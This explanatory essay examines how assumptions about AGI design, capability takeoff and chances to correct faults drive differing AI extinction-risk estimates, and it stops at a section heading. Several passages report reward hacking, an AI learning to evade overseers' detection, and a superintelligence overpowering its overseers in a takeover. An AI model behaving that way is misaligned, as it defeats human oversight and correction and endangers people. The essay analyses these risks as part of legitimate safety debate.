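# How assumptions about AGI architecture, capability jumps and chances to correct mistakes shape estimates of existential risk from AI

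## Existential risk estimates and the three assumptions behind them

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Some researchers think artificial intelligence could cause one, and many of them give a probability for it, known as P(doom). These estimates vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts his at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers any number a wild guess and doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

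Much of the disagreement between such views comes from three assumptions about what kind of highly capable AI people will build, whether its abilities will rise gradually or abruptly, and how many chances people will have to notice and fix mistakes.

### What the probability means

P(doom), the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe, is a degree of belief, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a subjective probability. A weather forecaster can base a 30% chance of rain on how often it rained on thousands of similar days, but there is no such record for an AI catastrophe because one has never happened. Someone whose P(doom) is 10% is about as confident that the catastrophe will happen as they would be of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten.

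Beliefs of this kind can still be better or worse. They must be consistent (a person's estimate of the risk by 2050 cannot be lower than their estimate by 2030), and a forecaster's record on other questions gives some reason to trust or doubt them. But the forecast itself is hard to check. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) recalls that Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, wants every prediction to have an objective measure of the outcome and a deadline, so that people can wait and see whether it was right. Harford observes that waiting is a poor way to test a prediction that all humans will die. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out in *Extinction Risks from AI* that nobody should test the extinction hypothesis directly unless they are already confident it is false. They add that even indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI,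 which increases the danger if it is real.

People base their estimates on weaker systems, the history of other technologies and arguments about how future AI will work, so the estimates are imprecise. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the risk at 10% to 20% in August 2026 and, as Scribner reports, described such numbers as gut feeling. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, the writer Liam Robins (2026) raised his estimate to 17.42%, from the 3.38% he had published about a year earlier. A careful person's estimate can therefore change fivefold in about a year, so the decimal places mean very little.

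The word "risk" is also ambiguous. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates four uses: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. P(doom) is only a probability, so someone can give a low estimate and still consider the problem a high priority. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

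### Outcome, deadline and condition

Two estimates are comparable only if they concern the same outcome, by the same date, under the same conditions. Often they do not.

Definitions of existential risk differ in which outcomes they include. Kasirzadeh follows the philosopher Toby Ord in counting both extinction and an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Gowers uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction caused by AI. A future in which billions of people live under a regime they can never remove would count under Ord's definition but not Gowers's. Grey and Segerie also distinguish existential risks from catastrophic ones, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population or more but leave recovery possible.

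The deadline can matter just as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four language models forecast the probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people. Their median forecast is 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, a more than thousandfold increase from changing only the deadline.

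Risk estimates depend on the conditions attached to them. One common condition is that developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 20% if developers build AGI before then and at zero if they do not, and thinks the two cases equally likely. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 20%, or 10%. Two people who share these views could publish different figures, 20% if they assume AGI is built by 2050 and 10% if they do not. Estimates can also be conditional on the speed of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, on the 10%-of-people definition, at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

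Four recent estimates show how this affects comparisons. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, posted one on social media in September 2026. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave another in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a third on stage in September 2025, which Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025). The fourth is the language models' forecast for 2050.

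| Forecaster | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | Harford |
| Irving | about 50% | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | none for the deaths; decisions of the next 2 to 10 years settle it | Irving |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | Axios |
| Four language models | 6% | AI causes the death of at least 10% of people | 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |

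Hubinger's 10% and the language models' 6% are further apart than the numbers suggest. Hubinger's estimate is for human extinction, while the models' is for any event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which includes extinction, and it covers about fourteen more years. Both differences should make the models' estimate higher than Hubinger's, but it is lower. Irving's figure is five times Hubinger's, but it has no deadline, so it is unclear how much of the gap reflects disagreement, and Irving disclaims any precision.

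Amodei's estimate is the hardest to interpret. He paired it with a 75% chance that things go "really, really well", which leaves no probability for outcomes in between, so it seems more like a rough division of hopes and fears than a forecast of a defined event. The Forecasting Research Institute nonetheless cites the same Axios report for a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, a more specific claim than Amodei's.

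Unlike those four estimates, one of the best-known pessimistic claims is conditional. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in a 2025 book that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, that Yudkowsky once told a journalist that the journalist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. That claim is stronger than the book's, because it also requires that someone build such a system, by such methods, within the journalist's lifetime.

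### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people in essentially all intellectual fields. AGI is a lower bar, but the term is vague. Kraus notes that Yudkowsky and Soares avoid it because people disagree so much about its meaning. The distinction matters for estimates because many arguments for catastrophe concern only superintelligence. A system that matches a good engineer can cause serious harm, but it could not necessarily defeat everyone who tried to switch it off.

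Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Its length depends on what one measures. Capability at intellectual tasks could rise within months, while economic output could take years to follow. Physical technology might lag further, since factories take time to build even when a highly capable AI designs them.

A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. A discontinuity is a jump in capability much larger than the earlier trend predicts. If a measure of capability doubles every three months for two years, it ends up 256 times higher, but anyone who plotted the first few doublings could have predicted this by extending the line. If the measure instead doubles once a year and then rises 256-fold in a single month, that month brings eight years of progress at the old rate, and nobody could have predicted it from the plot. Fast, smooth growth leaves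 people little time to react, and a discontinuity also leaves them without a forecast they could have used to prepare.

### How developers train language models

Today's leading AI systems are large language models, and several arguments about risk depend on how developers train them. Developers first run trillions of words of text through a model, which contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At each point the model predicts the next fragment of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the true continuation slightly more probable. After months of this the model can continue almost any passage plausibly, which requires a good deal of information about how people think and what they value. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers questions or attempts tasks, a human rater or an automatic check scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring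 behaviour more likely. Developers don't write the resulting behaviour line by line, as they would in ordinary software, and Kraus explains that it can't be read off the weights afterwards.

The text-prediction stage ties a model to human examples, whereas the reinforcement learning stage strengthens whatever scores well, including behavior its developers never had in mind. Grey and Segerie recount an extreme case in which OpenAI researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the score while training GPT-2, an early language model. The model still wrote fluent English but became as offensive as the training could make it. The researchers were asleep and discovered the mistake only after training had finished.

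That slip produced a small, harmless instance of misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The word "aims" here does not imply feelings. It is convenient to say that a chess engine aims to win because it defends its queen and sets traps, whatever goes on inside it. Misalignment is different from misuse, in which the system does what a malicious person asks.

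### Architecture, continuity and correction

Architecture means the basic design of an AI system: its learning algorithm, what developers train it on, and whether it pursues goals of its own. Assumptions about architecture affect estimates of how likely misalignment is and how visible it would be. Overseers can read the reasoning of a system that works through problems in English, to the extent that the written steps reflect the real ones. They would have to develop other tools before they could follow a system that reasons entirely in internal numbers.

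Continuity refers to whether AI capability rises gradually or jumps. It affects the length of the dangerous period, when AI systems could do irreversible harm and nobody can yet reliably control them. Grey and Segerie describe the alternatives as a longer stretch of potentially catastrophic risk or the sudden appearance of severe existential risk. A long period gives people more time to fix problems, but also more time for something to go wrong.

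Correction concerns how many faults people fix in that time. In one correction round, people notice a fault, find its cause and change the system before the harm becomes irreversible. The flipped sign in GPT-2 took one easy round to fix, because the output was obviously wrong and the model could not hide it or resist the repair.

The three assumptions are linked because a system's architecture and the speed of its capability gains affect how many chances developers have to correct mistakes. Suppose a successor to today's language models improves over three years until it is superintelligent. Its developers know roughly where to look for trouble, and tools that worked on last year's version mostly work on this year's. If each round of correction takes three months and removes half of the remaining dangerous faults, twelve rounds leave about one fault in 4,000. If a system with a new learning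 algorithm instead goes from early experiments to superintelligence in six weeks, its developers don't have time to complete even one round.

The unfamiliar design would cause difficulty even without the haste. If researchers had the same three years but understood the system so poorly that each round removed only a tenth of the remaining faults, 28% of the faults would remain after all twelve rounds. These figures are invented, and real faults are not interchangeable, but they show why the three assumptions tend to be linked. People who expect an unfamiliar kind of AI often have reason to expect a capability jump as well, which would leave few rounds for correcting mistakes. Those who expect more of the same kind of AI tend to be optimistic about all three assumptions. Disagreement about a single assumption can therefore make two risk estimates differ widely. Formal models that multiply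 the probabilities of several steps have to account for this dependence.

The invented figures also leave out the kind of fault that worries pessimists most. It appears only once a system is strong enough to overpower its overseers, so earlier rounds would not fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an AI weak enough to test safely operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone, so success with the weaker AI is little evidence of success with the stronger one. Kraus replies that they do not explain why conditions should change so abruptly. If capability grows in small steps, each generation differs only slightly from the last, and methods that worked on one have a fair chance of working on the next.

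Gradual capability growth is less reassuring if the catastrophe is also slow. Kasirzadeh distinguishes the usual "decisive" picture, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller AI-driven harms weaken markets, political institutions and public trust until a further shock causes a collapse with no recovery. On the accumulative picture, the damage builds up during the same years in which engineers can repair individual models, and much of what needs repair lies outside the models.

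## Arguments about the kind of AGI that will be built

Most estimates of AI risk assume something about how the first AGI will work, even when the assumption is unstated. Four assumptions are common. Developers may keep extending today's language models until they reach AGI. They may discover a new method that learns as a brain does. They may rely on many specialised services rather than a single general agent. Or they may adopt a design whose structure is supposed to keep it safe. In each case, the risk depends partly on where the system's goals would come from, how much of its reasoning people could inspect, and how much computing power it would need, since the computing requirement limits how many groups could build one.

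### Language models extended to AGI

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI at the Astera Institute, guesses that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance picture language models improving smoothly until they are superintelligent. Google DeepMind's safety plan likewise assumes that the current paradigm will continue, though experts disagree about whether current methods can reach AGI.

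Such a system would get its goals from human text and then from whatever reinforcement learning rewarded. People could inspect much of its reasoning as long as it stayed in readable English. The system would also need enormous computing power. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to an estimate that Byrnes cites. Only a handful of companies can afford computations of that size, so a government that wanted to supervise them would know where to find them.

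If AGI comes this way, the behaviour of today's models is evidence about it. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes describes how an optimist might reason that Anthropic's model Claude seems nice apart from some odd failures, and that it could keep getting smarter while developers fix them. That inference is weaker if developers reach AGI by relying much more on reinforcement learning, since less of the system's behaviour would come from human text.

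### Specialised services and no general agent

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could become superhuman at every task without anyone building a superhuman agent. Companies already develop software for particular jobs, and Drexler expected them to automate more and more of that development. The result would be a large collection of services, one translating, another designing circuits, another testing the designs. The collection would be general because its services could build new ones when a customer needed something that no existing service did.

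Each service would get its goal from the task its developers trained it for. If a service only designs circuits and has ten hours to do it, power over people would be of little use for that task. People might not understand how the services work internally, but they could inspect the information the services exchanged, and could use one service to check the work of another trained by different developers. A single service might need only modest computing power, so many companies could take part.

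If AI develops as a set of separate services, as Drexler described, a single AI is less likely to seize control. More of the remaining risk comes from people who misuse the services, or from societies that hand over too many decisions to them. Drexler acknowledged that someone could still assemble an agent from good enough services. Gwern Branwen had already argued, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), that people would have strong reasons to build agents, because a system that chooses its own actions and gathers its own data gets better results than one that waits for a person at every step.

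Language models have since supported part of each view. A single model can translate, program and draft contracts, whereas Drexler expected separate systems, and companies now sell such models as agents. But these models mostly run in separate sessions on bounded tasks, which is closer to Drexler's services than to a single agent pursuing a long-term goal.

### Designs intended to be safe

LeCun thinks AGI will require something other than language models. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system built around a world model, which learns from video and other observations to predict what will happen next. To act, the system predicts the result of a sequence of actions and computes a cost, a number that is high when the outcome is bad. It adjusts the sequence to minimize the predicted cost, takes the first step and plans again. Designers write part of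 the cost themselves, and that part stays fixed. LeCun calls this objective-driven AI and argues that designers can add guardrails as further cost terms, such as a heavy penalty when a robot swings a knife near people.

The designers of such a system could read its goals, but its predictions would be harder to inspect because the world model works with learned features rather than words. LeCun hopes world models will learn more from less data than language models do, but nobody knows how much computing power a human-level one would need.

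Readable goals are only as safe as what the designers wrote. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes lists LeCun's proposal among those with an unsolved alignment problem. A planner that searches for the best-scoring plan will also find plans its designers never considered. For example, a planner told that it is good for a human to be happy might drug the human by force. A guardrail against drugs would block that plan, but the search would then find another plan that the guardrails didn't cover.

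Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, would build AI without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't act. One part generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. Another part answers questions by weighing what the theories imply. The system could serve as a guardrail for a separate agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action causes serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was above a threshold.

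People could inspect more of this system than of the others because its theories are supposed to be explicit. It would probably need as much computing power as a leading language model, which would restrict it to well-funded laboratories. The main difficulty is that a good predictor is most of what an agent needs. A user could ask which action is most likely to make them rich, take that action, report the result and ask again. A short program could do the same without the user. The design therefore lowers the overall risk only if its owners refrain from using it this way and it is good enough at spotting danger to restrain the agents that other developers build.

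### Byrnes's case for a brain-like successor

Byrnes expects none of these to come first. *Foom & Doom 1* defends an old scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent almost without warning. This scenario has been unpopular among safety researchers since language models became prominent.

Byrnes's argument starts from the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The cortex has roughly 100 million repeating units with a similar layered structure, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random and learns everything from experience. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change them after humans split from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, science and computers, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah.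 Byrnes concludes that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists. Nobody has found the algorithm yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program that does what a cortex does.

The cortex shows that a general learning algorithm can exist, but it is much weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple enough for a small team to put together quickly. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, which leaves room for a lot of detail even though only part of it concerns the brain. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, says in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1* that the brain looks far more complex than a language model. He adds that modern language models took many years of research, even though a 30-page guide could convey the core of how they work.

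Byrnes next claims that language models lack this core. His test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. Byrnes thinks language models will never pass, whatever developers add to them, but says he won't argue for that view there. He gives more of a reason in the 2026 essay and its comments. Millions of people sealed in a world for thousands of years would invent language, mathematics and industry, he argues, because they would keep testing ideas, discarding the bad ones and building on the rest. Language models in the same position would have to update themselves on their own conclusions, and Byrnes expects their errors to compound until the whole system broke down.

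Byrnes also argues that learning algorithms differ in how much ability they get from a given amount of computation, so the requirements of language models are a poor guide to those of a successor. Based on his views of what the brain computes, he guesses that one consumer gaming card could train a human-level system from scratch with about 2 × 10²² operations, a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. In practice he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of people and groups could afford this, and regulators who watched only the giant data centres would miss nearly all of them.

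Byrnes's most unusual estimate is that superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research once the new method does anything impressive enough to look relevant to AGI. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario where language models lead to superintelligence, the same step takes millions of person-years.

The difference comes from imitation. A language model becomes useful early because it copies what people already know, but then it is hard to improve past that level. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did by playing Go and chess against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took little more. Byrnes thinks that any obstacle serious enough to stop a brain-like system short of superintelligence would also have stopped it from becoming useful.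 Once it was useful, developers could add more artificial neurons, run the system faster or make copies of it. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult 100,000 neuroscience papers.

### A sharp takeoff without self-improvement

Many people who expect a fast takeoff in capability rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Byrnes doesn't need it, and explains why with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

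rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. If closing the gap to superintelligence takes two million person-years of work, doing it in two years requires the equivalent of a million full-time researchers, which is why the scenario in *AI 2027* relies on automated ones. If it takes 20 person-years, ten people can do it in the same time. Byrnes accepts that AI would start improving itself somewhere along the way, but thinks this would only shorten an already short period.

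Byrnes estimates that the two thresholds will be at most two years apart, and perhaps no time apart, since a single training run might pass both. He therefore expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone has deployed the new method widely, in a world not very different from today's. It would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. He thinks a few intermediate generations wouldn't change this, because at least one step would still be big enough for the newer system to overpower everything before it. He also expects that by the time a brain-like AI could help with safety research, building a superintelligence would be easier than doing that research.

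### Why he expects ruthlessness

This would be catastrophic only if the system also had bad goals. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that it would have them, and he begins with the source of an AI's competence. Random actions almost never add up to a successful plan, so something in training must have selected actions that do.

A language model gets its abilities mostly from text prediction, which trains it to write what people would write. Byrnes illustrates this with admittedly made-up chances that a model produces a difficult proof: 1 in 10⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after text prediction, 1% after reinforcement learning from ratings, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Text prediction doubles the chance of success about 156 times, and all the reinforcement learning doubles it about 8 times. The model picks up human-like motives along with the behaviour,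 so when it acts kindly, the kindness is usually not a cover for other motives.

Brains don't copy in this direct way. Someone who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns what happens to people who queue, but will join only if they already want ice cream or want to fit in. A brain-like AI without human social instincts would treat everything it learned about people as facts it could use. Its goals would come from its reward function, code that scores what happens, and reinforcement learning pushes a system towards a high score by any available means. One game-playing program paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. If the reward depends on what overseers see, Byrnes expects the system to learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid doing harm.

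Developers of language models can partly defend against this by keeping the reinforcement learning gentle, so that the model stays close to behaviour it picked up from human text. Byrnes points out that a brain-like system has no such behaviour to stay close to, and would never become capable with only gentle reinforcement learning. It would also keep learning while it worked, so its ideas and plans might change in the months after it passed a safety test. Its overseers could read its reward function but might not be able to read its reasoning.

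In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that extending language models wouldn't avoid the problem. In his view, if they keep depending on imitation, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and someone will eventually build superintelligence another way. He thinks developers could push them further only by having them search for whatever achieves a goal, which would make them ruthless too. A commenter on the essay objects, reasonably, that a model that imitates people well might also have learned how people pursue long projects while caring about each other, and could build on that. Byrnes replies that over a long enough period, selection for what works would dilute whatever the model had learned from human text.

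Humans are the obvious counterexample, because on Byrnes's own account they run on reinforcement learning and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward function. In *Foom & Doom 2* he guesses that these instincts amount to dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and his main research project is working out what those lines are. He is therefore less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about whether the problem has a solution, but he expects that a brain-like AI would be ruthless if someone built it before anyone found a solution. Greenblatt is more hopeful about existing work. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, he says that methods such as training on human ratings and studying a model's internals would carry over to a new kind of system.

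| Kind of AGI | Source of its goals | What people could inspect | Computing power | Who could build it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended language model | Human text, then reinforcement learning | Written reasoning, while it stays readable | Very large data centres | A handful of companies |
| Brain-like system | A reward function | The reward function, little of the reasoning | One gaming card, on Byrnes's guess | Tens of thousands of people and groups |
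| Specialised services | A bounded task for each | What the services pass to each other | Modest for each service | Many companies |
| LeCun's planner | Cost terms, partly written by designers | The written cost terms | Unknown | Depends on the computing power |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | None, if the design works | Explicit theories and probabilities | Probably similar to leading models | Well-funded laboratories |

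The choice between these rows can change an estimate greatly. Byrnes associates people who worry mainly about language models with a P(doom) of 5% to 50%, meaning the probability of human extinction if AI progress continues. In early 2026 he gave his own as 90%, with many caveats. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 90% if AGI is brain-like and 10% otherwise. Their overall estimate is 14% if they give brain-like AGI a 5% chance and 50% if they give it a 50% chance, and that choice is a judgement about algorithms nobody has invented yet.

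### Would someone have found it already?

One reply to Byrnes is that a far better method would be worth a fortune, so someone should have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but gives a few examples of valuable ideas that arrived later than they could have, including wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. Neither is much like a technology on which companies have spent billions. His better argument is still the cortex, which shows that there is a better method left to find.

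Greenblatt thinks the stronger objection is that someone will have a worse version of the new method just before the breakthrough. This version may need a thousand times as much computing power as a brain, but developers will be able to run it in the data centres built for language models, and they will combine it with those models to get results sooner. Greenblatt expects a large cluster to be automating much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

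Greenblatt also reads the AlphaZero example differently. Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. Even for AlphaZero, he estimates that going from a skilled player to far above the best human, a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations of human ability, took 30 to 300 times more computation. He expects future AI to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation as it matches the best people. If that rate held throughout, the same 5.5 standard deviation gain would take nearly 40,000 times more computation.

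Byrnes asks what bottleneck could slow progress after the breakthrough, and inefficient early versions are a plausible one.

### Language models as finders of the successor

Another reply is that language models will reach superintelligence before any rival approach gets going, or will discover the rival approach themselves. Byrnes answers the first possibility only by saying that he doesn't believe it and that the world will find out soon enough. He responds to the second by predicting that language models will help researchers the way search engines and programming tools do. He adds that he wouldn't much care if he were wrong about this, because the dangerous system would arrive either way.

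Whether language models find the new method would still affect the size of the risk. If they did, the first to have it would probably be the companies running the most models. There are few such companies, and governments can find them. The companies would also have capable AI assistants for safety work, if those assistants were trustworthy. But the discovery could come much sooner than it would from human researchers alone.

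In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten responds to people who take comfort in the idea that AGI needs a new paradigm. He grants for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI, and estimates how long a new paradigm would take to arrive. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so by this rule the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years from 2026. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, which gives sixteen years for an advance on that scale.

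A simple formula reproduces these figures. If the last such advance came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than *r* further years is *a*/(*a* + *r*). The median wait is therefore *a* years, and there is a 25% chance that the next advance comes within *a*/3 years, which is three years for something like the transformer and a little over five for something like deep learning. Alexander notes that many people who believe in language models expect AGI about that soon anyway.

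The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance as important as the transformer, and more than 48 years for one as important as deep learning. Each estimate relies on a single past interval, and such an advance needn't be the one that leads to AGI. The arithmetic is therefore a reason to doubt confident claims that a new paradigm is decades away, but it can't show that one is close. Byrnes's own guess in 2025 was "probably 5 to 25 years". The formula gives only about a 38% chance that the next advance as important as the transformer will arrive in that range, and a 36% chance that it will come sooner.

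Alexander expects a smooth transition from language models to whatever replaces them. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but most of that time was spent scaling up, and the data centres now exist. He expects laboratories to stay with language models while they keep improving and, if progress stalls, to try existing alternatives until one works. Progress would then resume where it left off, at about the old rate. Byrnes could accept Alexander's dates but reject the claim that progress would resume at the old rate, since he thinks the new method would need hardly any scaling.

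### The mathematical results of 2026

Recent results in mathematics are a serious test of Byrnes's forecast that language models would remain productivity aids. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question about when polynomial functions can be reversed (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published ten more results in August. That month, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) still judged AI models nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians.

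The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described a failed attempt to settle it, although Claude improved a known result on a related problem. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the day after the announcement.

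Byrnes had used this problem to explain why nobody had found the core of intelligence. *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize, and that many proofs look elegant once someone has found them. The first proof was far from elegant, and a language model helped produce it. A shorter proof may exist, so this does little to refute the idea that intelligence has a simple core, but it makes it more plausible that language models could help find such a core.

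"Productivity aid" no longer describes what language models do in mathematics. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, a contribution that search engines don't make. But because Alpöge guided the search, this proof isn't an example of a model choosing and running a research programme alone.

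Byrnes's broader claim about the limits of language models is harder to test this way. Mathematics suits them unusually well because there is a vast human literature to imitate and a computer can check the answers. Founding a company offers much less to imitate and far fewer ways to check the results. In August, before the Riemann proof, Byrnes argued that the new results were small additions to human mathematics that experts could absorb using ideas they already had. He contrasted them with AlphaZero, which rebuilt and surpassed centuries of Go knowledge in days. The Riemann proof somewhat weakens that defence. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Until someone extracts the proof's ideas, nobody can say how far they go beyond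 existing mathematics.

People can trust the proof without understanding it because the Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement, and a program can confirm that the steps lead to it. Nobody has an equally exact statement of what it would mean for an AI to be safe, so overseers who couldn't follow a system's reasoning would have no comparable check.

Byrnes adjusted some of his views during 2026 but kept the main one. He no longer says that language models will "plateau", because he thinks they can keep improving in some respects without ever matching people in others, and he has said that he would probably have been surprised by how much they can now do. He remains confident that they couldn't invent technology centuries ahead of ours, but is less sure that they couldn't wipe out humanity. In July he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* arguing that language models needed a long series of small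 improvements because they depend on data and computing power, and that a brain-like system therefore wouldn't need one.

He also still thinks that language models owe most of their ability to imitation. In August he estimated that reinforcement learning might supply as little as 0.01% of the information a model takes in during training, even if it used half the computing power. Critics answered that a few bits that shape a model's goals can matter more than millions that record facts. Byrnes concluded that if so little reinforcement learning already makes models cheat and pursue scores ruthlessly, developers who use much more of it should expect worse behavior.

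## Arguments about gradual and abrupt capability growth

Byrnes expects a sharp takeoff because a new method would need little further research. Most other arguments for an abrupt rise depend on AI doing the research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". This loop, known as recursive self-improvement, need not lead to an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also applies the term to cases where AI only speeds up progress by some multiple, or where the gains soon fizzle out.

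### When self-improvement speeds up

Bostrom models an AI's rate of improvement as optimisation power (the effort put into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it). When AI does some of the research, effort rises with the AI's capability. Difficulty usually rises too, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Growth speeds up if effort rises faster than difficulty.

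Suppose a company has 90 human researchers and AI systems that do the work of 10 more. Each time the AI's capability doubles, it does twice as much research, while the number of humans stays the same. The first doubling requires 100 researcher-years of work, so it takes one year. The table shows how long later doublings take if each requires 1.5, 2 or 3 times as much research as the one before.

| Doubling | AI's share of the effort | Cost rises 1.5 times | Cost rises 2 times | Cost rises 3 times |
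|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 1.0 years | 1.0 years | 1.0 years |
| 3rd | 31% | 1.7 years | 3.1 years | 6.9 years |
| 5th | 64% | 2.0 years | 6.4 years | 32 years |
| 7th | 88% | 1.6 years | 8.8 years | 100 years |
| 9th | 97% | 1.0 years | 9.7 years | 248 years |

If each doubling requires three times as much research as the last, progress keeps slowing, because the research effort never more than doubles. If each requires twice as much, the time per doubling settles at about ten years. If each requires one and a half times as much, progress slows for the first five doublings, while humans still do much of the work, and then speeds up for as long as the research required keeps growing at that rate. Someone who saw only the first five doublings would probably conclude that self-improvement was running out.

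*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold with a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the gain AI feeds back into research with how quickly further research gets harder. In that model, growth starts to amplify itself when the system crosses a stability boundary that isn't tied to any particular level of intelligence.

Bostrom offered his equations only as illustrations. One of his curves reaches infinity after 18 months, and MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes his caution that recalcitrance could not stay constant as a system approached the physical limits of information processing. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to his book, says he called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. Most of the takeoffs that people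 now model as "fast" would be moderate by his definitions.

The guide also contains an objection to Bostrom's argument. The main reasons to expect low recalcitrance, such as a stock of spare hardware or unread text, are one-off gains that developers may already have used up. As *Superintelligence 6* puts it, the case for a fast takeoff then depends on optimisation power rising enormously. Later models try to estimate whether it would rise that much.

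### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

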